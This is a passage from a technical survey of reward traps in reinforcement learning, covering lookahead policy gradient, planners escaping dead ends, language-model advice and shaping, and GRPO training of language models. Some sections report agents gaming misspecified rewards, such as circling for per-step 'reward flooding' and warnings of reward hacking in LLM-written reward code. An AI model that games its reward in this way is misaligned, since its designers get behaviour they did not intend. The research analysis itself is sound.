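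Koren and colleagues list the policies at which learning can stop for each lookahead depth. Their list shows that the lookahead has to stretch from the first state where the policy always goes left to the last one, which isn't quite the same as the distance to the reward. A policy that goes left only in s₃ and s₄ stops ordinary policy gradient, but one step of lookahead is enough to correct it.

A competing reward can increase the required depth. With the earlier reward of 0.1 for going left in s₀, staying there is worth 1. At depth 4, the agent can plan to climb, collect the large reward once and return to its old policy. This plan is worth 1.04, so the agent leaves, though only by a small margin. If going left gives a reward of 0.3, staying is worth 3 and the same plan is worth only 1.82. The agent must then plan to collect the large reward four times before climbing looks better than staying,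 at 3.10. That requires a depth of 7, even though the best policy is worth 6.56, more than twice as much as staying.

### When the return falls first

On the tightrope, the second step gives a reward of 1 for going right and -10 for going left. One step of lookahead is enough here, because the agent can plan on going right in the second state.

But a plan isn't yet a habit. If the policy goes right in the second state with probability q, arriving there is worth

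q × 1 − (1 − q) × 10 = 11q − 10

which is negative until q exceeds about 91%. With episodes starting equally often in every state, ordinary policy gradient waits for this before it steps right from the start, so its return rises steadily. Policy Gradient with Tree Search starts moving towards the second state at once, so its return falls for a few iterations before it overtakes ordinary policy gradient and reaches the optimum much earlier. Anyone who stopped training when the return fell would stop too soon. If the agent learns by acting in the real world, it also suffers those losses for real.

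Koren and colleagues' third task is a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 10 in the corner opposite the start and two cells with a penalty of −10. Each move fails 1% of the time, and the initial policy moves at random. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary policy gradient learned to avoid the penalties by staying in the starting corner, while lookahead of depth 1 or more learned to reach the goal. A depth of 1 can be enough even though the goal is 18 steps away, probably because a random policy sometimes reaches the goal, so its values reflect the reward slightly. When episodes could start anywhere, both methods did about equally well.

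Lookahead also barely helped on a task with ten states, two actions, and random transitions and rewards. Every state can lead to every other, and rewards are plentiful, so the agent doesn't need several coordinated changes to improve.

### Fewer places to stop

The examples follow from a theorem. Learning with depth m can stop at a policy only if

V(s) = maxₐ (TᵐQ)(s, a)

in every state that the policy visits. In words, the agent can't gain by choosing an action and then m more actions freely before returning to its policy. Now suppose a policy passes this test at depth m. A plan with m − 1 free choices is also a plan with m free choices, in which the last one happens to follow the current policy. No such plan can beat the policy either, so the policy passes the test at depth m − 1 as well.

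The set of policies at which learning can stop therefore never grows as depth increases, and the worst policy in it never gets worse. Optimal policies always stay in the set, and with unlimited depth they are the only ones left. But the set doesn't have to shrink with each increase in depth. On the tightrope, it shrinks once, at depth 1, and then stays the same.

Koren and colleagues do not say which finite depth is enough. Discounting gives a crude answer, since each application of T brings any table of values closer to the optimal one by at least a factor of γ. A policy at which learning stops therefore falls short of the best return by at most γᵐ times the largest gap between the optimal action values and its own. For the always-left policy in the corridor, this bound rules out stopping at depths of 62 or more, although 39 is enough. With γ = 0.99, such a guarantee typically requires hundreds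 of steps.

The theorem shows where learning can stop, but not how large a trap's basin is, and so how often learning stops there, or how fast learning converges at finite depth. The experiments used exact models and tasks of at most 100 states, so they don't show how the method would perform with a learned model or a neural network. *SoftTreeMax* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2022) had already combined tree search with policy gradients and neural networks on Atari games, but did so to reduce the variance of the gradient rather than to get a learner out of a trap.

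### Planners that teach a policy

A planner can also produce whole trajectories for a policy to learn from. Guided policy search (2013) is the classic example. *Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control* (2013) explains the motivation with walking robots. Almost every pattern of motor torques makes the robot fall, so a learner that samples only from its own policy gets only poor returns. Guided policy search instead samples from good trajectories that an optimizer computes with a model of the robot. It then weights each sample by how probable it is under the learner's policy compared with the planner's distribution.

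Later versions dropped the weights and split the work into two phases, as *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) describes. In the control phase, a planner or local learner finds a simple policy for each of several starting states. In the supervised phase, a neural network learns to imitate them all. A single network may not be able to do this, so most versions also push the simple policies towards what the network can reproduce. The planner or local learner still has to find a route to the goal, but the network can then copy it. Imitation therefore avoids the misleading gradient, because the network doesn't have to discover that the first step pays off.

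*Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making* (2015) credits guided policy search with avoiding "bad local optima" but notes that the paper uses the term colloquially, so it may not mean traps in the strict sense.

Current methods often learn the model too. In the TD-MPC family, a neural network compresses the robot's observations into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how it changes. A planner tries out sequences of H actions in this model and scores each by

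r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γᴴV(zₕ)

where h = H, the rewards are predictions and V(zₕ) is a learned estimate of everything after the last planned step. The robot carries out the first action and plans again. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, describe how recent variants train a policy on the planner's choices. TD-M(PC)² keeps the policy close to the plans stored in memory, BMPC imitates the planner and refreshes old plans, and BOOM gives more weight to imitating actions with high estimated value.

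The policy in turn suggests plans, and the value estimate ranks them, so an error in either affects which experience the robot collects next. Boyalakuntla and colleagues tried to weaken this loop by penalizing end states on which several value networks disagree and by favoring actions from episodes that went well. Their method brought large gains on some humanoid tasks. On a maze, however, it and the three variants above all ended with nearly the same return, far below the benchmark's target. This would be consistent with the agents all getting stuck in the same place, but the researchers did not examine where the agents stopped.

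CACTO combines trajectory optimization with a learned policy to deal with local optima. Grandesso, Alboni and colleagues (2022) point out in *CACTO* that an optimizer can itself settle on a poor trajectory unless it starts near a good one. So the policy proposes a first trajectory, the optimizer improves it with a known model, and the policy learns from the result.

*CACTO-BIC* (Alboni, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026), a later version, concentrates on the border between basins. If the optimizer reaches a good solution from one side and a poor one from the other, the true cost jumps at the border. The neural network that estimates the cost smooths this jump into a slope, from which the policy learns to cross to the better side. *CACTO-BIC* therefore starts more trajectories where the network's estimates are uncertain. This gave comparable results with 30–40% of the trajectories.

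They tested the method on tasks with three obstacles, starting from a region where a gradient-based optimizer has trouble finding the best path. CACTO-BIC reached a similar cost to PPO in a third of the training time with a point-like robot and 7% of it with a robot arm (medians of 5 runs). The comparison reflects the benefit of a good model as much as the quality of the algorithm, because CACTO-BIC had exact, differentiable equations of motion and PPO had to learn from trials.

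### Planners in dead ends

A planner can fail because its optimizer misses the best plan, or because the plan it scores highest leads back into a dead end. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) addresses the first problem by adding randomness to the optimization, which helps it escape local minima. Better optimization doesn't solve the second problem, because it makes the planner find that highest-scoring plan more reliably.

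In *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this second failure in planners that are given a picture of the goal. The planner converts the current view and the goal picture into latent states and looks for actions that bring the predicted latent state close to the goal's. It uses no reward or value function. As in Lehman and Stanley's maze, the distance ignores walls, so in a dead end every short plan that leads out can look worse than staying. Zhao and colleagues call these regions latent traps, though they aren't traps in the strict sense, because staying there earns no reward.

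Planning again at every step doesn't help the agent escape a trap, because the planner has no record of what it has tried. The same state and goal lead to the same plan, apart from random variation. If the agent's chance of leaving is at most q at each planning step, it stays for at least (1 − q)/q steps on average, which is 99 steps when q = 1%. It is no more likely to leave on the hundredth attempt than on the first. A larger search can change q, but the agent never leaves if q is zero.

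Their remedy, Episodic Kernel Repulsion, stores the latent states the agent has actually visited during the episode and makes plans that end near them more expensive:

cost = distance to goal + λ × c × ρ

The factor c is the average distance cost of the current candidate plans, so the same λ works for models with very different scales. The repulsion ρ lies between 0 and 1. It is the average of exp(−x²/2σ²) over the few nearest stored states, where x is the distance from the end of the plan to each state and σ sets how far the repulsion reaches. If c is 800 and λ is 1.5, the extra cost is 1,200 for a plan that ends on top of stored states, 728 for one that ends σ away from them, and 13 for one that ends 3σ away.

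As the agent revisits a dead end, staying anywhere in that region scores worse and worse, until an exit becomes the best option. Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on how long this takes. Each further step in the trap has to end at least a minimum distance from every remembered state, and a trap of limited size has room for only so many such places. The proof assumes that the planner proposes an exit, that the exit doesn't score too much worse than staying, and that the model's predictions are accurate enough. Even then, escape can take a long time, because the agent may explore the whole dead end first. In one ant-robot maze, the median escape took 53 steps.

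They tested the method with two world models on four tasks, with 150 episodes each. LeWM is a model with one level, while H-JEPA plans on three levels, with the upper ones setting subgoals. AntMaze and FourRoom have walls. Push-T and Cube are short tasks in which a robot moves an object. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Model and task | Without memory | With memory | New tasks, without | New tasks, with | With memory, untuned |
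|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, AntMaze | 19.3 | 30.0 | 25.3 | 38.7 | 26.0 |
| LeWM, FourRoom | 41.3 | 62.7 | 34.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| LeWM, Push-T | 40.0 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| LeWM, Cube | 26.7 | 39.3 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| H-JEPA, AntMaze | 66.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| H-JEPA, FourRoom | 92.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| H-JEPA, Push-T | 10.0 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
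| H-JEPA, Cube | 50.0 | 64.0 | 41.3 | 56.0 | 48.7 |

The "new tasks" columns show the tuned settings on tasks that were not used for tuning. The last column shows the original tasks with one setting for all eight cases. Success rose in all eight cases with tuning and in seven without it, but only two of the untuned gains were statistically significant. In seven of the eight cases, the tuned method did at least as well as a planner with four times as many samples, while using no more than 1.5 times the original computation.

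To test whether memory causes the escape, Zhao and colleagues took 160 moments when LeWM was stuck, replayed each episode to that point, and continued it with and without the memory. Memory raised the share of these episodes that reached the goal from 20% to 38% on FourRoom and from 3% to 7% on AntMaze. It did not raise the share on Push-T (33% without, 29% with) or Cube (3% both ways). So escape from dead ends is a good explanation for the gains in mazes, but the gains on tasks that involve moving objects probably come at least partly from something else.

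Random changes to the cost, scaled to match the repulsion, made the rescued agents less successful than leaving the cost unchanged. In the main tests, storing the planner's predicted states instead of real ones removed most of the benefit. Memory has drawbacks too. The repulsion doesn't fade near the goal, and in 1 of 100 AntMaze episodes with H-JEPA, it pushed the agent away after the agent had arrived. The agent also loses this memory when the episode ends, so it has to escape the same dead end again next time.

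A learner could instead correct the misleading distance. The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) scores plans with a value function learned from recorded trajectories. Such a function can reflect the length of an actual route to the goal if the recordings include one.

### Short horizons and wrong predictions

A value estimate at the end of a plan can extend a short horizon, but only if the estimate accounts for the goal. Boyalakuntla and colleagues' planner looks three steps ahead. Suppose a three-step planner in the corridor uses the values of an agent that always goes to the trap. Walking three steps right and then following that agent's policy is worth 0.95³ × 81.5 = 70, while going straight to the trap is worth 95. With these values, every horizon shorter than 40 steps leads to the trap. Three steps would be enough with the optimal values, because the plan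 to the right would then be worth 135.

A longer horizon may not help an agent that learns its model from its own experience. If the agent has never reached the goal, its model has no data on the reward of 1,000, so it could predict forty steps accurately and still expect no reward in the cell where they end. The planner then stays in the trap for the same reason policy gradient does. An outside model, or a picture of the goal, supplies the missing information.

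Long plans are also more likely to contain prediction errors. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 40 steps are right only 67% of the time. Searching more plans adds to the problem because the planner picks the one that looks best, which tends to be one the model overrates. Suppose all plans are equally good and the model misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans then appears 1.5 better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 appears 3.2 better.

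In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) observed a plan fail even though its predicted cost was lower than that of a plan that succeeded. The task was to push a T-shaped block to a target position with a small pusher that also had to end in the right place. Chen replayed the first ten commands in 16 situations, then varied only the number of improvement rounds for the next plan, keeping all later planning the same. With 4, 8 and 12 rounds, the agent succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 situations, respectively. In one situation, further rounds lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure.

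Both lost successes came from one of the eight scenes, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. It also doesn't isolate the cause, which could be errors in the model's predictions, the distance measure, or the later decisions.

One defence is to search for corrections near the action that the existing policy would take, as the planner in *Back on Track* (2026) does. Implausible actions push the model away from its training data and produce errors that the search can exploit. Staying near the policy's action reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It may also hinder a trapped agent, because the search then centres on the action that keeps the agent in the trap.

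## Advice from language models

A planner needs a model that predicts where each action leads, and many tasks have no simulator or equations that could serve as one. But someone can usually describe the task in words or take a picture of it. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can often infer from a description that the agent has to find a key before it can open a door, and a vision-language model can also do this from images. The agent is still a separate and usually much smaller network that learns by trial and error.

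An agent can use a language model's output during learning as a reward, a potential, a term in the advantage or a set of suggested actions. The choice matters mainly when the advice is wrong, because it determines how easily the agent can recover.

### MIRA and the advantage

*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) describes a PPO agent that consults a language model only occasionally and stores the answers in a memory graph. The graph links the final goal to subgoals, such as picking up a key, and links each subgoal to short stretches of behaviour that should achieve it. Each stretch consists of observations and actions, stored with an estimated reward and a confidence score.

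Before training, the language model uses a description of the task to generate the graph's first subgoals and routes. The agent later adds parts of its own routes if they are new or earn more reward than the stored ones, and deletes those that go unused for a set number of episodes. If its behaviour matches almost nothing in the graph for several episodes in a row, it queries the language model again. A filter discards answers that the language model assigned a low probability or doesn't reproduce when queried repeatedly. The remaining answers either join the graph or make certain actions somewhat less likely.

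After collecting a batch of experience, MIRA compares each step with the stored stretches and calculates a utility:

Uₜ = c × r̂ × ρ × similarity

The similarity is high if the agent took the same action in about the same place. The factor ρ measures how far the two subgoals overlap, as the number of terms they share divided by the number of different terms in both. "Pick up key" and "drop key" share one term (the key) out of three, so ρ is 1/3. A step that matches nothing gets a utility of zero. The learner then replaces the advantage A with

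ηA + ξU

During training, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0, so the advice fades. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) presents a simpler version without η.

The utility depends on the action, so unlike a baseline, it changes the average update and can guide the agent. It applies only to the current step, whereas rewards add up over later steps, so utility collected later doesn't count in favor of an earlier action.

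### What the theorem on non-vanishing updates assumes

When rewards are rare, nearly all advantages are close to zero and ordinary PPO hardly changes its policy. Nourzad and Joe-Wong prove that the utility can keep learning going. If the average size of the advantages is at most ε, then

size of the update ≥ ξ × size of the utility's own update − a constant × ε

The proof assumes that advantages and utilities are bounded, that ξ stays below η, and that PPO limits each policy change. It also requires the utility's own update to be clearly above zero, so the agent must occasionally take some of the stored steps. The proof covers the size of the update but not its direction, so it holds for bad advice as well as good.

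One assumption, that the utility is multiplied by the average size of the advantages, seems to undermine the result. The theorem takes that average to be at most ε, so both terms on the right of the bound shrink in proportion to ε, and the bound no longer guarantees a positive update. The theorem is informative only if the utility is unscaled, as in the main description of the method.

A trap is also a harder case than a rare reward. Suppose an agent in the corridor heads straight for the trap, worth 100, but 1% of the time first steps right, towards the goal, worth 1,000. It then turns back, so the step right has an advantage of −9.2, which a utility between 0 and 1 can't outweigh. Scaling the utility would make this worse, because the average size of the advantages at the start is only 0.18. The utility has to be on the same scale as the rewards at stake to get the agent out of the trap.

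Fading out the advice has a similar limit. Nourzad and Joe-Wong prove that the shaped update approaches PPO's as ξ goes to zero, and that MIRA can then stop at any policy where PPO can stop. This keeps wrong advice from distorting the updates forever, but if the agent is still in a trap that PPO can't escape when the advice has faded, it stays there.

### Results with few queries

On FrozenLake, a grid of slippery ice with holes, three prompts before training were enough to speed up early learning, though ordinary PPO eventually reached about the same return. The other tasks were grid worlds that the agent saw as images, and the first four had four runs each. PPO almost never succeeded on one task that required crossing a field of lava. On two tasks with doors, MIRA succeeded about twice as often as an agent that used ready-made skills from a language model.

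Nourzad and Joe-Wong also compared three ways of using a language model on a version of DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal square:

| Method | Use of the language model | Queries per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | Term in the advantage | About 30 | Steady improvement |
| LLM4Teach | Agent imitates the language model's choices | Over 500 | Faster at first, similar final return |
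| LLM-RS | Plans become a shaping potential | Over 50 | Faster at first, lower final return |

In a separate test on DoorKey layouts that the agents hadn't seen in training, the simpler version of MIRA succeeded in 95.3% of episodes and LLM4Teach in 97.0%, which is not a significant difference.

The quality of the advice mattered. With Gemma 3 as the language model, the stored routes included a door check after every pickup, which wasted steps. Switching to a less suitable language model late in training, with the filter off, slowed learning and lowered the final return only slightly.

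The distractors in some of these tasks are objects or rooms that give no reward. The experiments therefore show that stored advice helps when rewards are rare, but they don't show that it gets an agent out of a trap.

### A language model's score as a potential

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model rate from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing its current subgoal g. They multiply the score by a constant c to get a potential Φ(s, g) and add

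γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

to the reward. By the shaping theorem, such an addition leaves the best policy unchanged however wrong the scores are. Hounwanou and colleagues checked this on a task with three states and four potentials, one of them with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward. The best policy was the same each time.

The guarantee is weaker for the algorithm as written, which uses the old subgoal in both terms. Suppose the score for "pick up the key" reaches 1, and the next subgoal, "open the door", starts at 0.2. The agent is credited with the 1, but the next step subtracts only 0.2, so the agent keeps a bonus of 0.8c (before discounting) for completing the subgoal. Such bonuses can change which policy is best, especially if a revised plan sets the same subgoal again. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation.

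The numerical check also misses the condition that end states need a potential of zero. With a constant potential of 1, the published value of the best policy falls from 0.9 to 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.9². The last term is the discounted potential of the end state and should have been removed. Leaving it in does no harm in a task with one end state, but it can make the trap the better choice when the trap and the goal both end the episode.

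Hounwanou and colleagues also trained agents on a small DoorKey grid, with three runs of 30,000 steps each, but turned the shaping off because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their computer. Ordinary PPO succeeded in 28.1% of late episodes and the agent with language-model subgoals in 9.3%. That agent never got past its first subgoal, because the language model wrote instructions such as "Move down to reach the wall" and the program that checked for completion recognized only instructions such as picking up an object. The experiment therefore tests neither the shaping potential nor a reward trap. LLM-RS did use potentials from a language model, and its lower final return fits the theorem's main limitation, which is that keeping the best policy the same doesn't ensure that the agent finds it.

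### Suggested actions

The adviser can also leave the reward alone and propose actions. In VARL, a method that Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better*, tested with soft actor-critic, GPT-5 receives recent situations from training and returns a suggested action for each. The learner then reduces the following quantity, along with its usual objective:

−λ log π(suggested action | s)

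An added term in the training objective makes the agent imitate the action the language model suggests. A gate turns this term off if the agent already gives the suggested action its highest value estimate or, for continuous actions, if the suggestion is close to what the policy already does. On most tasks, the imitation ended after 30,000 steps.

Imitation should suit a trapped learner better than a small change to the advantage. For a softmax policy, imitation raises the suggested action's preference at the rate λ(1 − π), whereas policy gradient raises it at π times the advantage. If the agent picks the action 1% of the time, 1 − π is 0.99 and π is 0.01. Imitation can raise the preference before the agent has tried the action, and a negative advantage doesn't change the sign of the imitation term. But the suggestions cover only situations the agent has recently been in. In the corridor,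 the agent also has to collect the reward of 1,000 enough times before imitation ends that its value estimates favor going right.

Wu and colleagues tested VARL on ten tasks, including two with a real robot arm. It learned faster than soft actor-critic alone, particularly where rewards were rare. Compared with two methods that train a reward model on a vision-language model's judgments, VARL did about as well on two tasks and better on a third. It used 3 queries covering 1,500 situations, while the other methods used 5,000 queries each, covering 250,000 samples for one and 640,000 for the other. The robot arm learned to reach a target in about 3,000 interactions and to push a cube to a target in 30,000 to 50,000.

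On a drawer-opening task, λ = 50 worked best, while too much advice (λ = 100) held back the agent's own learning. None of the ten tasks has a small reward that competes with a larger one, so the predicted advantage for trapped learners is untested.

### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

A vision-language model can also supply the reward itself. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined earlier methods in which a network converts an instruction and the game's images into lists of numbers, and the agent gets more reward the more similar the lists are. Huang and colleagues found that the similarity stayed high when they reversed the images, negated the instruction, swapped the order of two tasks or removed one of them. Such errors are false positives, meaning rewards for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction.

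The agents that used these rewards often did worse than agents without them. The table shows scores for one of the two reward models in the study. The scores combine the success rates on all parts of a task and are comparable only within a column:

| Added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
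| Image-based reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Image-based reward and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Corrected reward | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Corrected reward and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of false positives in Montezuma's Revenge by replacing the vision-language model's rewards with simulated ones based on the game's internal state. The agent had to complete a list of instructions and leave through a door. All runs succeeded with an exploration bonus alone, and adding accurate rewards for each instruction did not change this. The success rate fell to 73.3% when the agent also got small rewards for coming near the right places, and to 16.7% when it could collect the reward for a later instruction without completing the earlier ones.

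In this last case, the agents kept pursuing the reward for the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key they needed to open it. They stayed near the start despite the exploration bonus. Completing every instruction would still have earned the highest total reward, so unless discounting made that total worth less than what the agents were already earning, the advice had created a trap in the strict sense.

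In another simulated comparison, missing rewards did less damage than false ones. An agent that gets no reward for a correct step can still find the goal by exploring, but a false reward gives it a reason to stop. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' result that a heuristic that is too low is safer than one that is too high.

The correction, called BiMI, therefore makes rewards rarer. The agent is rewarded only once per instruction, and only if the similarity passes a threshold that about 90% of correct examples reach. BiMI also subtracts from this reward the share of steps on which the instruction recently appeared to be fulfilled. An instruction that appeared fulfilled on 80% of steps earns a reward of 0.2, and one that appeared fulfilled on 2% earns 0.98.

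BiMI tripled the MiniGrid score, but the exploration bonus alone still did better. Combining the two clearly beat the bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, a survival game, the agent has to drink repeatedly, and BiMI penalized drinking because it happened often.

### Reward functions written as code

More recent systems have a language model write the reward as a program, which can use facts such as whether the agent is carrying a key. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied how such programs go wrong. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for 13 tasks and trained PPO agents on them, usually in 10 runs. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the grid tasks:

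| Task | No added reward | First version | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

One common failure was "reward flooding". On DoorKey, one program gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. With the γ of 0.99 used here, circling earns a discounted return of about 1.3 over a long episode if two of every three steps go forward, while solving the task earns at most 1. Unless the program also gave a large bonus for finishing, the agent was maximizing the reward as written, so the failure came from a wrong reward rather than a local reward trap.

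Other programs misused the task's interface, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. A full description of the interface removed these errors from the programs used for training. A few programs gave bonuses too small to guide the agent.

To repair a program, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on it for 500 episodes and checked the results. For instance, an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning about reward hacking. They then gave the language model the program, the results and any warnings, and it wrote a new version. The model could revise a program up to three times.

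The revised programs did much better, but the warnings account for only part of the gain. With a general list of common mistakes and no specific warnings, programs still reached 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. When the prompt for the first version also included the list and a full description of the interface, revision made no statistically significant difference in any of six tests with three language models. With this fuller prompt, Claude Opus 5's first versions reached 84.2% on KeyCorridor, compared with 52.1% for Haiku's.

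The warnings could also mislead the language model. Two running tasks had no defined success, so their success rate was always zero. The warning about reward hacking therefore appeared every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. On one of these tasks, training without an added reward for the same total number of episodes gave a return of 882, compared with 525 when the language model revised the reward.

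The grid tasks have rare rewards and no built-in trap. These programs are also not potential-based, so they are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Ranking distant outcomes

Advice helps against a trap only if it ranks the distant outcomes correctly. In the corridor, a language model that knows only the two rewards would recommend going right even if the goal were too far away to be the better choice. The adviser therefore needs a rough idea of the distances and the discount. It also has to know what each outcome requires. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward for walking to the door ranked a locked door above the key that opens it.

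Fading out the model's advice over time and using potential-based reward shaping both limit the harm from a wrong ranking, but neither frees a trapped agent. Checking the advice against the true reward can do more, if the check doesn't count the trap as a success.

Comparing several pieces of advice removes the need to define success in advance. Wang and colleagues had the language model write three reward functions independently, tested each briefly, and then trained fully with the best one. On DoorKey this raised the success rate from 58.3% to 92.3%. If each function works with a probability of 58.3%, the probability that at least one of three works is almost exactly the same, at 1 − 0.417³, or 92.7%. In a trap task, the selection would have to use the true discounted return. In the corridor, a single test run that reliably reached the goal would then score 135 against the trap's 95, even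 if nobody had known that the goal was there.

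## Traps and guidance when the learner is a language model

Language models can be learners as well as advisers. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, often on tasks where a program can check the answer. The model answers a prompt, such as a math problem, and usually receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. It writes the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward comes only at the end. Many analyses therefore treat a complete answer as a single action, which makes each prompt a bandit with an enormous number of arms.

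An untrained agent in a corridor moves at random, but a language model has learned from a huge amount of text before it receives its first reward. Because of this prior knowledge, its starting policy is likely to produce some good answers and very unlikely to produce others.

### Group-relative advantages and the starting-model penalty

The most common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simplified PPO. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes, GRPO has no learned value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

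advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. The baseline is the group's average reward, so it reflects only what the model can already do.

If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update, whether the answers are all right, all wrong or all half right. But if one answer gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0.5, its advantage is 2.65, the same as if the other seven got 0. The hard part is therefore sampling the better answer at all.

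Many versions of GRPO also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. They subtract β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that the current model π writes. Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, give the policy that maximizes the reward minus this penalty:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

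An entropy bonus leads to the same formula without the factor π₀(y). Suppose only one answer to a prompt is correct and the starting model writes it once in a million tries. With β = 0.1, the penalty's formula multiplies the answer's weight by about 22,000, which raises its probability to 2.2%. The penalty allows this large improvement, but the learner needs an average of 125,000 groups of eight tries to sample the answer once.

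With partial credit, the penalty can also change which answer is best. Suppose a half-right answer earns 0.5 and a fully right one earns 1, and the starting model gives the first half the time and the second once in a million tries. The formula favors the fully right answer only if β is below about 0.038. Above that, a model that stays with the half-right answer is already at the optimum of its training objective, so more training won't move it to the fully right one.

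### Why an error in the reward can help

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (April 2026) analyzed which answers gain probability during training. They distinguished the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the reward used in training, which may contain errors. Their theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a softmax policy that computes its preference for each answer from a list of the answer's features.

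If the answers share no features, each answer's preference changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, as in the earlier bandits. Under exact gradients the average score never falls, so an answer that scores below the starting model's average keeps a negative advantage and rarely gains probability. Scoring such an answer slightly wrong usually does no harm, unless it is the best answer.

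Errors on very unlikely answers also have little effect at first, but the theorem's guarantee of this weakens quickly as training continues. With features of length 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the effect on the policy is guaranteed to stay below 1% if the answers' starting probability is at most 0.01 / exp(10T), where T is the step size times the number of updates. This limit is about 5 in 10 million for T = 1 and 2 in 100 billion for T = 2.

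Mediocre answers are the ones that can attract probability and stall learning. Take three answers with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79%. The table shows how fast their preferences grow at the start, first with the true reward and then with the mediocre answer wrongly scored as −1:

| Answer | Starting probability | Growth with the true reward | Growth with the error |
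|---|---|---|---|
| Best (1) | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre (0.8) | 0.20 | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| Bad (−1) | 0.79 | −0.300 | −0.016 |

The mediocre answer's preference grows 17.5 times as fast as the best answer's under the true reward, but with the error, only the best answer's preference grows. Shang and colleagues ran exact policy gradient on the same three rewards. The policy trained on the true reward first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stagnated, while the policy trained with the error moved directly to the best answer. The difference in training time grew as the best answer's starting probability fell, and runs with sampled gradients showed a similar trend.

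They proved that this difference can be arbitrarily large. If the best answer starts with probability p, learning from the true reward takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13), while learning with the error takes at most on the order of 1/p. However, the ratio of these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when p is one in a million. The theorem therefore guarantees a long delay, but it does not guarantee that the error makes learning many times faster.

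To use such an error deliberately, a designer has to know that 0.8 isn't the best available reward, and the learner must have some chance of finding the better answer. Potential-based shaping can't produce the same effect here because, in a single-step task, it subtracts the same number from every answer's reward.

The same mechanism makes some errors in the training reward harmful even when they don't change which answer gets the highest reward. If a worthless but common answer gets a reward of 0.8, the policy can get stuck on it, just as it does on a mediocre answer.

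Features that answers share can shorten or lengthen the delay. Learning the mediocre answer needn't block the best one if their features point in similar directions, but the policy may never reach the best answer if those features point in opposing directions.

### Half credit for half an answer

Shang and colleagues tested this idea on real language models by adding two formatting constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO and two kinds of reward. One gave 0.5 for each constraint the response satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

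When the starting model satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing rewards could lead it to learn both. When the model satisfied the two constraints about equally often at the start, both kinds of reward tended to work. A model that keeps earning 0.5 when it could earn 1 under the same reward is in a trap in the strict sense.

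To see how this could happen, suppose a model satisfies the easy constraint 90% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. Only 13.5% of groups of eight answers then contain a fully correct one. In another 49% of groups, the rewards are a mix of 0.5 and 0, so partial credit reinforces almost only the easy constraint. In the remaining 37%, every answer gets 0.5 and there is no update. All-or-nothing rewards produce an update in only 13.5% of groups, but always in favor of fully correct answers.

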